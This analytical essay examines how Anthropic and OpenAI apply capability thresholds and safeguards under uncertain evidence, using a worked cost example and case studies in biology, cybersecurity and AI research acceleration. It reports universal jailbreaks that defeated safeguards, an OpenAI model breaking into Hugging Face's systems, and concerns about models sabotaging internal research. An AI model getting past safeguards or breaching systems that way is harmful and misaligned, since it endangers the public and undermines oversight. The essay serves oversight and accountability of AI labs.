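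For safeguards, the equivalent of an inflation cap is a minimum that the lab may exceed but never go below. Anthropic's plan to keep its protections at least as strong as ASL-3 sets such a minimum. OpenAI's competitor clause allows the company to lower its minimum when a rival behaves badly.

The case for discretion depends on the information being truly private. If an outsider could verify a saver's needs, a contract could state how much to save in each case. Kehoe likewise says in the Minneapolis Fed's *The Veil of Discretion* that if the US central bank has no special knowledge, society "can just tell the Fed" what to do. Kehoe would also require the Fed to explain any large miss to Congress in detail. Much of what AI labs know is private only because they keep it so. They could let outsiders run the dangerous-capability tests and see the results, and the more they share, the weaker their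 claim to discretion becomes.

Labs also differ from the modelled central bank because outsiders may later learn what a lab knew, for instance after an incident. Athey and colleagues note that a fixed cap may then no longer be best, and that an arrangement that responds to the decision-maker's record may do better. A bigger difference is that they assume the cap is enforced, because society legislates it, whereas a lab that sets its own floor can usually lower it.

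### A worked example

The following invented numbers show where bias does damage. Suppose one model in five is dangerous, and a dangerous model causes a loss of 100 if a lab releases it without safeguards. Using safeguards prevents that harm completely but causes a loss of 10. The average loss per model is then 20 if the lab never uses safeguards and 10 if it always does.

A fixed test can improve on both. Suppose it misses 10 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 30 percent of safe ones. The missed models are 2 percent of the total and add 2 to the average loss per model. The lab applies safeguards to the 42 percent of models that the test flags (18 percent that are dangerous and 24 percent that are safe), which adds 4.2, for a total of 6.2.

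In this version of the example, a judge who weighs all the evidence replaces the test. The evidence is reassuring for half of the models, and none of these is dangerous. It is unclear for 40 percent, each of which has a 0.3 chance of being dangerous, and alarming for the remaining 10 percent, each of which has a 0.8 chance. Overall, one model in five is still dangerous.

An unbiased judge applies safeguards whenever the expected harm exceeds their cost, which happens when the chance of danger is above 0.1. The judge therefore applies them in both the unclear and the alarming cases, so the average cost is 5, and judgment does better than the fixed test. A biased judge pays the full cost of safeguards but bears only a fifth of the harm, so a disaster costs this judge 20. Safeguards then seem worthwhile only when the chance of danger is above 0.5, so the judge skips them in every unclear case.

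| Who decides | Reassuring evidence | Unclear evidence | Alarming evidence | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: safeguards always | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Unbiased judge | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Judge who bears a fifth of the harm | 0 | 12 | 1 | 13 |

Each entry shows how much that kind of case adds to the average loss. The biased judge's average loss is 13, which is 8 more than the unbiased judge's, and the whole difference comes from the unclear cases. It is also higher than the average loss under a rule to use safeguards every time.

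A judge who bears more than a third of the harm will apply safeguards in the unclear cases and make the same decisions as an unbiased judge. Making the judge liable for part of the damage could therefore be enough to correct the effect of the bias. A judge who bears less than an eighth of the harm will ignore even alarming evidence, and the average loss rises to 20.

A penalty for going without safeguards could also work if, as with an escape clause, it is the right size. In an unclear case, the biased judge expects to lose 6 without safeguards and 10 with them, so a penalty above 4 changes the decision. A penalty above 10 would make the judge apply safeguards even when the evidence is reassuring. With a penalty between 4 and 10, the judge decides correctly every time.

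If the penalty is a fine, somebody else receives the money and society's average loss is still 5. If the penalty is pure waste, such as a pointless delay, which economists call money burning, society also loses at least 4 on the half of models that are safe, and the average loss rises to about 7. Amador and colleagues concluded that the best arrangement never requires money burning when there are only two possible states, but Ambrus and Egorov showed in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* that it sometimes does.

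Using the fixed test as a floor avoids the need for a penalty. The judge must apply safeguards to every model the test flags and may add them to any other. Even the biased judge can then only help, because someone who counts a fifth of the harm will add safeguards only when they are clearly worth having. The average cost cannot exceed 6.2 if the lab doesn't game the test. The floor protects against a biased judge, but an unbiased one might do better without it, because the test will sometimes flag a model that the other evidence has cleared.

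### How each kind of lab would decide unclear cases

The two judges in the example act the same way when the evidence is clearly reassuring or clearly alarming, so we learn almost nothing about a lab's judgment when it releases a plainly harmless model or applies safeguards to a plainly dangerous one. When the evidence is unclear, we would expect a prudent lab to activate safeguards as a precaution and a self-excusing lab to treat the lack of proof as a reason to go ahead.

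A prudent lab will often look overcautious in hindsight. In the example, 70 percent of the models that the unbiased judge protects in unclear cases turn out to be harmless. A lab that never protected a harmless model would probably be setting its threshold for protection too high.

The cost of the safeguards also matters. With a 0.3 chance of danger, even the biased judge will accept safeguards that cost less than 6, and even the unbiased judge will refuse those that cost more than 30. The two judges decide differently only when the cost is between those figures. Taking a cheap precaution, such as a filter that customers barely notice, is therefore little evidence that a lab is prudent, and a lab that declines a ruinously expensive one may still be prudent. Delaying a profitable release in an unclear case would be much stronger evidence.

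The two kinds of lab are also likely to differ in how hard they try to resolve unclear cases. The unbiased judge would accept a loss of up to 7 for a test that settled an unclear case, because the test would cut the expected loss from 10 to 3. The biased judge would accept a loss of only 3, because going without safeguards seems to carry an expected loss of just 6, which the test would cut to 3. Self-excusing labs are therefore likely to leave more cases unclear. They might also describe alarming results as unclear, or unclear ones as reassuring, so outsiders need to see the results themselves and not only the lab's summary.

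Time inconsistency also predicts that a lab whose promises have become inconvenient will mostly loosen its requirements, and will do so when a finished model is waiting for release. A lab that is simply learning should instead tighten some requirements and loosen others as evidence comes in.

When a borrower misses a target, the lender's staff may be unsure whether the programme can recover. In these unclear cases, a prudent lender would refuse some waivers, while one with its own reasons to keep lending would grant nearly all of them. If Kydland and Prescott are right, granting nearly all of them would do damage beyond the individual loan, because governments that expected a waiver would try less hard to meet the next target.

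## How have labs decided when the evidence was unclear?

When Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not tell whether the model had crossed its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Over the next sixteen months, Anthropic and OpenAI faced several more unclear cases, in biology and then in cybersecurity. They were mostly cautious in judging whether a model was dangerous, but more lenient in judging whether the safeguards were good enough.

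### Biology

Anthropic's policy at the time required its stricter ASL-3 safeguards if a model had reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. When Anthropic applied the safeguards to Opus 4, it said it had not determined whether the model had reached the threshold or was sufficiently far below it. It described the step as proactive and allowed by its policy. Under the policy's wording, the step looks more like compliance, since uncertainty alone triggered the requirement. The requirement worked as the buffer that Karnofsky had recommended.

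Anthropic had judged that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the ASL-3 safeguards, and it released Claude Sonnet 4 under the older ASL-2 standard. But according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started work on the safeguards before it had a model that might require them, and they were ready when the unclear case came.

The filters needed moderately more computing power and sometimes blocked harmless questions. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it harder to copy a large model's weights unnoticed. Anthropic later wrote that it did all this "at reasonable costs". The decision is weaker evidence of prudence because the burden was low, and Anthropic had also edited its security requirements that month.

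The uncertainty remained in February 2026, when Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

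A late trial result can still confirm that the current model is dangerous. If an old model helped novices a great deal, a stronger successor would presumably help them at least as much. But if the old model gave little help, the successor might still give more, so slow trials can hardly ever clear the current model. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty weakened its case.

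OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for the user. It was the first system OpenAI deployed at the High level in biology, and OpenAI added a two-stage monitor to block dangerous answers. It has treated later models the same way, on mixed evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model, reports that every model scored below the median expert's 42 percent on a test of correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but above the median expert's 22.1 percent on a virology test. When OpenAI judges whether a model has reached a threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers so that they don't hide the model's ability.

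Some critics think the labs have been too slow to see the danger. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that flawed assessments may create a false sense of security. They think assessors give too much weight to tacit knowledge, the skills people learn at the bench rather than from text. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. If they are right, a model's failure on tacit-knowledge questions is weak evidence that it is safe. This matters little for Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent, which got the safeguards anyway, but more when a lab decides that a model has not reached a threshold.

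Anthropic made such a decision about its next threshold, for novel weapons. Its August 2026 Risk Report says that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) points out that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" these attackers. Since a revision in May 2026, the model must "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. But "significant uplift" sounds a lot like "significantly help", so Anthropic might well have reached a different decision under the old wording.

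It is less clear that Anthropic gained much from that answer. Its plan for the novel-weapons threshold requires little beyond ASL-3, and it was already filtering biology heavily. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks Anthropic "moved some goalposts" on what its Mythos 5 model could do, while also imposing "draconian classifiers on everything biological". Those filters hinder legitimate researchers, because dangerous and useful biology overlap. Anthropic cites captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom.

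### Cybersecurity

OpenAI, by contrast, placed models below its High threshold in its first cyber determinations. In November 2025 it described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as "very capable" in cybersecurity but below High, though it expected models to reach that level soon. It also judged GPT-5.2-Codex to be below High, because the model did not operate consistently enough.

OpenAI used three tests. One gave the model hacking puzzles, another (CVE-Bench) asked it to find and exploit real flaws in web applications, and the third (Cyber Range) asked it to carry out whole attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI considered passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. A model that fell just short on one test could therefore stay below High, although the Safety Advisory Group also looked at other evidence. Anthropic's policy for Opus 4 had instead placed the burden of proof on showing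 that the model was below the threshold.

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model to pass all three tests. It did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the puzzles and only slightly better on CVE-Bench, at 90 percent against 87. But it completed 80 percent of the Cyber Range scenarios, up from 53 percent. It solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security firm Irregular gave it.

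OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said simply that the model "hits" High. The restrictions on customers were fairly light. Anyone who logged in had the advanced capabilities by default, but people who often used them for high-risk work had to verify their identity. OpenAI also sent some risky requests to a weaker model.

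OpenAI then had to decide whether these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Its testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks (methods that reliably get past a safeguard) and found six complete ones. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, it got prohibited answers to about 78 percent of the test requests.

OpenAI judged the jailbreaks its testers had found "not blocking" and decided to fix them later. It reasoned that jailbreaks are hard to find, that monitoring would still catch people who used them, and that it could respond quickly to any that became public. This reasoning has some merit, since the testers were attacking one layer of several, with earlier models behind it. But a lab could hardly have reached the same conclusion under a rule requiring it to fix every known universal jailbreak before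 release.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The High rating also mattered because OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against a highly cyber-capable model going rogue, for instance by sabotaging research inside the company. Days after the release, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place, which could violate California's AI safety law. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

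OpenAI's reply depended on how it read its own text. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. Readers could think the safeguards were required for every High cyber model used internally, but OpenAI said it had meant only models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability.

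Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, had read the relevant documents and answered that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

OpenAI's evidence on autonomy was weak. It conceded that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes and expert judgment. But in the same system card, it wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also seen the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours.

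None of this proves that the model had the autonomy OpenAI had in mind. Still, OpenAI took precautions because it could not rule out High cyber capability, but took its inability to measure autonomy reliably as permission to proceed. The same caution about autonomy would have required the extra safeguards, which OpenAI did not have ready. It monitored internal use only after the fact and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

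California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling appears to have followed. The dispute therefore ended, at least in public, with OpenAI's interpretation of its own text still standing.

### Critical capability

The next unclear case came after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Working from public accounts of the incident, Calvin and the Midas Project's founder told Fortune (2026) that the model appeared to have reached Critical. State governments also had to ask for more information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that it had joined a coalition of 15 states seeking answers.

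On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI also slowed its work on new models. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the latest models it meant to deploy while it strengthened the environments in which it trains and tests them.

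This was probably the most expensive precaution OpenAI took in any of these cases. It was narrower than the development halt the framework requires for Critical models, and an outsider would struggle to judge whether two weeks was enough. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the warning. By then it no longer described the case as unclear, and its *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model meets the Critical threshold. At first, OpenAI planned to give only a group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work.

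Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, but the company still kept Mythos 5 from general release because of the model's hacking ability. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic waited until it had safeguards ready for Fable 5, which has the same weights but broader filters. Thezvi concludes that these frameworks are serious but not literal. He expects labs to act when a model is obviously dangerous, whatever the wording, and to find a way around the wording when a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless. He credits both companies with mostly good release decisions, but still wants them to honour a threshold when they think it "should not count", because they made the commitment for moments when they would be tempted to rationalise.

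### Eleven months without filters

A cautious decision protects people only if the safeguards are running. Anthropic first deployed its biology filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 they blocked nothing on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers covered by Anthropic's first weapons threshold.

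The cause was a software flag meant for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nothing the filters would have caught reached a reviewer. Anyone looking for the problem afterwards had to go back to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic did this by having another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message a person had sent. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from exercises in which contractors were asked to seek dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

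That is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic also acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example testing for dangerous answers. The attacker's messages would have looked like part of the exercises, and staff read only a small sample of the exercise messages.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and building a weapon would take sustained help. Thezvi is less sure, since an attacker stuck on one step might need only one good answer. They agree that there may be other gaps like this one that nobody has found, which is more worrying.

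The discovery also led Anthropic to revise an earlier rating. In February 2026, while the filters were still off, it had rated the risk from its models as very low. In August it revised that February rating to low because the first report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Neither label is strictly defined, so readers can't tell how much the estimate rose. Anthropic separately raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that models themselves act harmfully, from very low to low because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

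The gap seems to have been an accident rather than an excuse. It resembles the case of Sri Lanka's misreported arrears, in which money was paid out on the basis of wrong information. But the IMF's Board ruled on Sri Lanka's error, while Anthropic investigated its own and chose the new rating itself. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for an outside review of the August report.

### Counting the decisions

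The two labs made at least seven decisions on unclear evidence, not counting any about Anthropic's threshold for AI research. Four favoured caution: the biology safeguards for Opus 4 and for ChatGPT Agent, the High cyber rating for GPT-5.3-Codex, and the warning about Astra. The three that went against caution were OpenAI's decisions to release GPT-5.3-Codex despite the known jailbreaks and to release it without the safeguards against its going rogue, and Anthropic's judgment that its models had not reached the novel-weapons threshold. The count also excludes the classifier gap because nobody decided to leave the filters off.

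Labs chose caution in four of the seven cases, a slightly better record than if they had always excused themselves. But in all four, the lab went on to release the model. When OpenAI decided against caution on GPT-5.3-Codex, caution would have meant holding back a finished model until the safeguards were better. Time inconsistency would lead us to expect leniency in that situation.

The count is also unreliable because cautious decisions are more visible. A lab that activates safeguards has to explain them to customers, and gets some credit for doing so. But if it decides a threshold has not been reached, it may need only a sentence to say so, as with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and readers can't tell from that sentence whether the decision was close. Suppose a lab faces 20 unclear cases, takes precautions in five and announces all five. If outsiders learn of only two of the other 15, the lab will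 seem to have been cautious in five of seven cases rather than five of 20.

Some cautious decisions also stay hidden, since a lab may shelve or delay a model for safety reasons without saying so. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had a model it called Model 2, which was stronger than Mythos 5 and which it did not plan to release. Thezvi suggests several possible reasons, including that the model is too dangerous or that Anthropic built it for internal work, so it is hard to know whether the decision counts as caution.

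Labs could remove much of this bias by publishing the scores and passing marks for every major model, including those they judge to be below a threshold. OpenAI does part of this by printing older models' results beside new ones, which shows that GPT-5.2-Codex came within three points of its successor on CVE-Bench. Labs disclose failures less consistently. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its missing filters. A lab that never looked for such a gap would have a cleaner public record than one that found it.

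## How did Anthropic decide that its AI research threshold had been met?

That count left out the best-documented unclear case, Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic worries about this ability because faster progress could bring every other threat sooner, perhaps before safeguards are ready. In February 2026 the company concluded, though uneasily, that the threshold had not been met. By November it had reworded the threshold three times and then declared it met. METR saw much of the evidence, including figures missing from Anthropic's public reports, so outsiders can compare what Anthropic published with some of what it knew.

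### Ruling out the old threshold

Before its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy set a threshold at the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from a model with harmful goals and explained how the company had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic said it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like."

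Anthropic handled the doubt fairly sensibly. It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6. The report covered much the same subject as the affirmative case, so Anthropic took most of the precaution without deciding whether the model had met the threshold. That precaution was easy to take, though, because a company can write such a report without delaying anything.

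Later that month, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported this rating. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought revealed little about the risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are bad at estimating such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could take over the work completely.

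METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on later evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had apparently reached the right answer by a poor method, which might not work as well with a stronger model.

### Three rewordings between February and July

Version 3.0 of the policy replaced the old threshold on 24 February, before METR's review appeared, and also dropped the commitment to pause. The new threshold is based on how fast AI is progressing overall. AI would meet it if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year."

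Readers noticed that this could mean AI doubling either the rate at which models improve or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, from April, Anthropic chose the rate at which models improve. It said the change did not significantly affect the substance of the policy, although the policy's changelog lists "some substantive changes".

The two meanings differ greatly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a year, so that models improve as if they had nine times the computing power. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one.

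*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much extra work this would take. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic's research. Cotra's simple model assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. If computing power stays the same, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine (3²) times as much labour. On the same assumptions, AI that only doubled researchers' productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.4 (√2) and overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

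The April wording therefore set a much higher threshold than a doubling of productivity, which Anthropic very probably passed well before November. Cotra guesses, with wide uncertainty, that AI now multiplies the labour of Anthropic's researchers by about ten, and reports that staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

Version 3.4, from July, dealt with another ambiguity by specifying that AI does not meet the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose new ideas became so hard to find that progress without AI would fall to half its old pace, and AI tools brought it back up. AI would then be doubling progress compared with a world without it, but nobody would observe any acceleration. Anthropic excluded this case because it wants the threshold to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI still, and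 a steady pace might continue without leading to that.

Anthropic had a reasonable argument for each change, and it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." But the April and July changes both resolved an ambiguity in a way that made the threshold harder to meet, and the July wording took effect one week before Anthropic next assessed its models. A lab that wanted to avoid the threshold might have done the same, although it would probably have drafted the rest of the test differently.

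The current test offers two ways to meet the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double the baseline. To set the baseline, Anthropic considers both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The second way also requires that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

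Parts of this threshold are easy to meet, since Anthropic can rely on a forecast and only has to find AI's role plausible. The baseline is more demanding, because a long burst of progress that had little to do with AI would raise it, and progress would then have to be even faster to double it.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

The August Risk Report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code for the company's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators (the measures that should move first) suggested that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had causes other than AI, but it thought AI had since done much to sustain the faster pace.

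Anthropic was less sure in the private version, as Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used the private figures to calculate that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

The public statement was true, because 1.97 is less than 2, but it was unhelpful. Few people who read "less than a factor of 2" would guess 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Nobody can measure AI progress accurately enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so Anthropic had about as much discretion over this number as over a phrase like "significantly help", even though the threshold looks exact.

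METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

In 2025, this kind of doubt had been enough for Anthropic to apply stronger safeguards to Opus 4. But the research threshold counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is, so the doubt in August had no automatic effect.

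The word "expect" might have justified an earlier determination. The July wording was already in force, and a lab with an indicator at 1.97 and better models on the way could reasonably expect to pass 2 soon. Anthropic could reply that it thought the estimate was too high and that it also had to judge whether the acceleration would continue. Both answers are defensible, which is a problem for a test meant to give early warning.

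### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published a second, broader study on the same day. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from mid-August to late October, the equivalent of two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, as described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models for the work.

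METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was.

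METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. He also cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work.

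The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. An earlier Anthropic system card had put the speed-up at about 1.7, and adding recent internal models raised it to about 1.9.

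METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a legitimate safety reason, but a company would also want to withhold such information for commercial reasons. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what it had to leave out. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter.

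Cotra, who had not seen the redacted material either, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Someone else could accept the same figure of 1.9 and disagree, because the policy leaves Anthropic to decide how much of the acceleration in late 2025 belongs in the baseline. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to that acceleration.

### Three versions of a prospectus

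Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the same time. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, contains a preliminary prospectus for investors. Companies have a strong reason to keep a prospectus accurate because investors can sue if it is misleading, whereas nobody has a comparable right to sue over a misleading Risk Report.

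*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares Anthropic's original disclosure with two amendments. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based the determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

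One day before the last amendment, Anthropic published the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and wrote there that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The two statements are compatible because the system card is about one model, while the filing is about where Anthropic's research is heading. METR's findings came out between the two amendments and may or may not have hastened the change.

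There is a good case for acting on a forecast, because by the time test scores show that progress has doubled, the research behind them is already over and the lab may be well into the next round. OpenAI's first definition of Critical self-improvement has this weakness. Anthropic avoided this delay by making its determination before its current models had met the test.

But forecasts are much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not disclose in the filing which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected from them and when. Its forecasts for those models were among the evidence that METR could not publish. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so people who followed the policy but not the share offering could easily have missed the determination.

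It is also unclear whether the news was bad for Anthropic. Saying that AI is doubling its rate of progress may make a lab look like a good investment, whereas admitting that its model could help someone build a biological weapon brings it little commercial benefit. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic also described the dangers, including a loss of human understanding and control over parts of its own work. Still, the determination is weaker evidence of candour than it would be if investors were sure to dislike it.

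### What the determination required

At this threshold, Anthropic's policy calls mainly for projects, including ambitious security research and systematic tests of the alignment of the company's models. Anthropic aims to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, including staff or models that behave suspiciously. It also wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders in its bug bounties. The policy sets no deadlines for these projects, and Anthropic had launched the security research in April, seven months before it decided the threshold had been met.

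The policy requires Anthropic to delay only if it has a clear lead or if all its competitors are careful. Neither condition seems to have been met in November, when Anthropic had close rivals and no agreed way to judge their safety. Anthropic therefore probably did not have to slow down, although it was free to do so.

The determination also revealed a problem with the policy's wording. Anthropic's duty to get a full external review of a heavily redacted Risk Report depends on whether a model has crossed the research threshold. In November, the company concluded that it had met the threshold, but it didn't name any model that had crossed it. Read literally, the policy may not require such a review until a model crosses the threshold. The delay provisions are better drafted, since the one that applies when Anthropic has a clear lead also covers a model that it "will imminently develop".

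In the filing, Anthropic said that it was still "evaluating the implications" of its determination. Twenty days later, its chief executive announced a slowdown. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

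These steps all went beyond what the policy appears to have required. The pause in releases was probably the most expensive one for a company that sells access to its models, but it was a response to misuse rather than to faster research. The 14-day wait addresses the research threshold most directly, because it briefly stops a new model from helping to build the next one.

The six-week training delay may have postponed dangerous capabilities very little. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated a median postponement of two to three days in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). This may be partly because smaller-scale research continued during the delay. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to fix its security, since that benefit does not depend on how much the delay slows progress.

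### Precaution or an empty trigger?

Anthropic's conduct can look like candid precaution. It let METR examine sensitive data for eleven weeks and publish a conclusion less reassuring than its own. It declared the threshold met even though its newest model had not clearly reached it and, only a few months earlier, most of the relevant researchers had doubted that the threshold had been crossed. It then accepted a delay that nobody could have forced on it. A lab looking for excuses could have used the wide range of METR's estimates to justify waiting months for better data.

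A more sceptical observer would note that, in rewording its threshold, Anthropic twice chose the more demanding meaning, and that in August it gave the public a firmer answer than it gave in private. When it declared the threshold met, it withheld the forecasts behind the decision and had not yet worked out what the decision implied. The decision triggered no automatic halt and set no deadline for stronger safeguards. By contrast, when a government misses an IMF performance criterion, its next payment stops unless the Board grants a waiver.

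These accounts disagree more about how much the determination burdened Anthropic than about the facts. If Anthropic had declared the threshold met in August, its policy would have required little that it was not already doing, and METR was about to review the report anyway. That gave Anthropic less reason to slant its answer, but it also makes an honest answer less impressive. The November slowdown is better evidence of prudence because it required a real sacrifice. But the policy did not require the slowdown, so Anthropic could end it early without breaking its commitments under the policy.

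## When have labs changed a commitment instead of meeting it?

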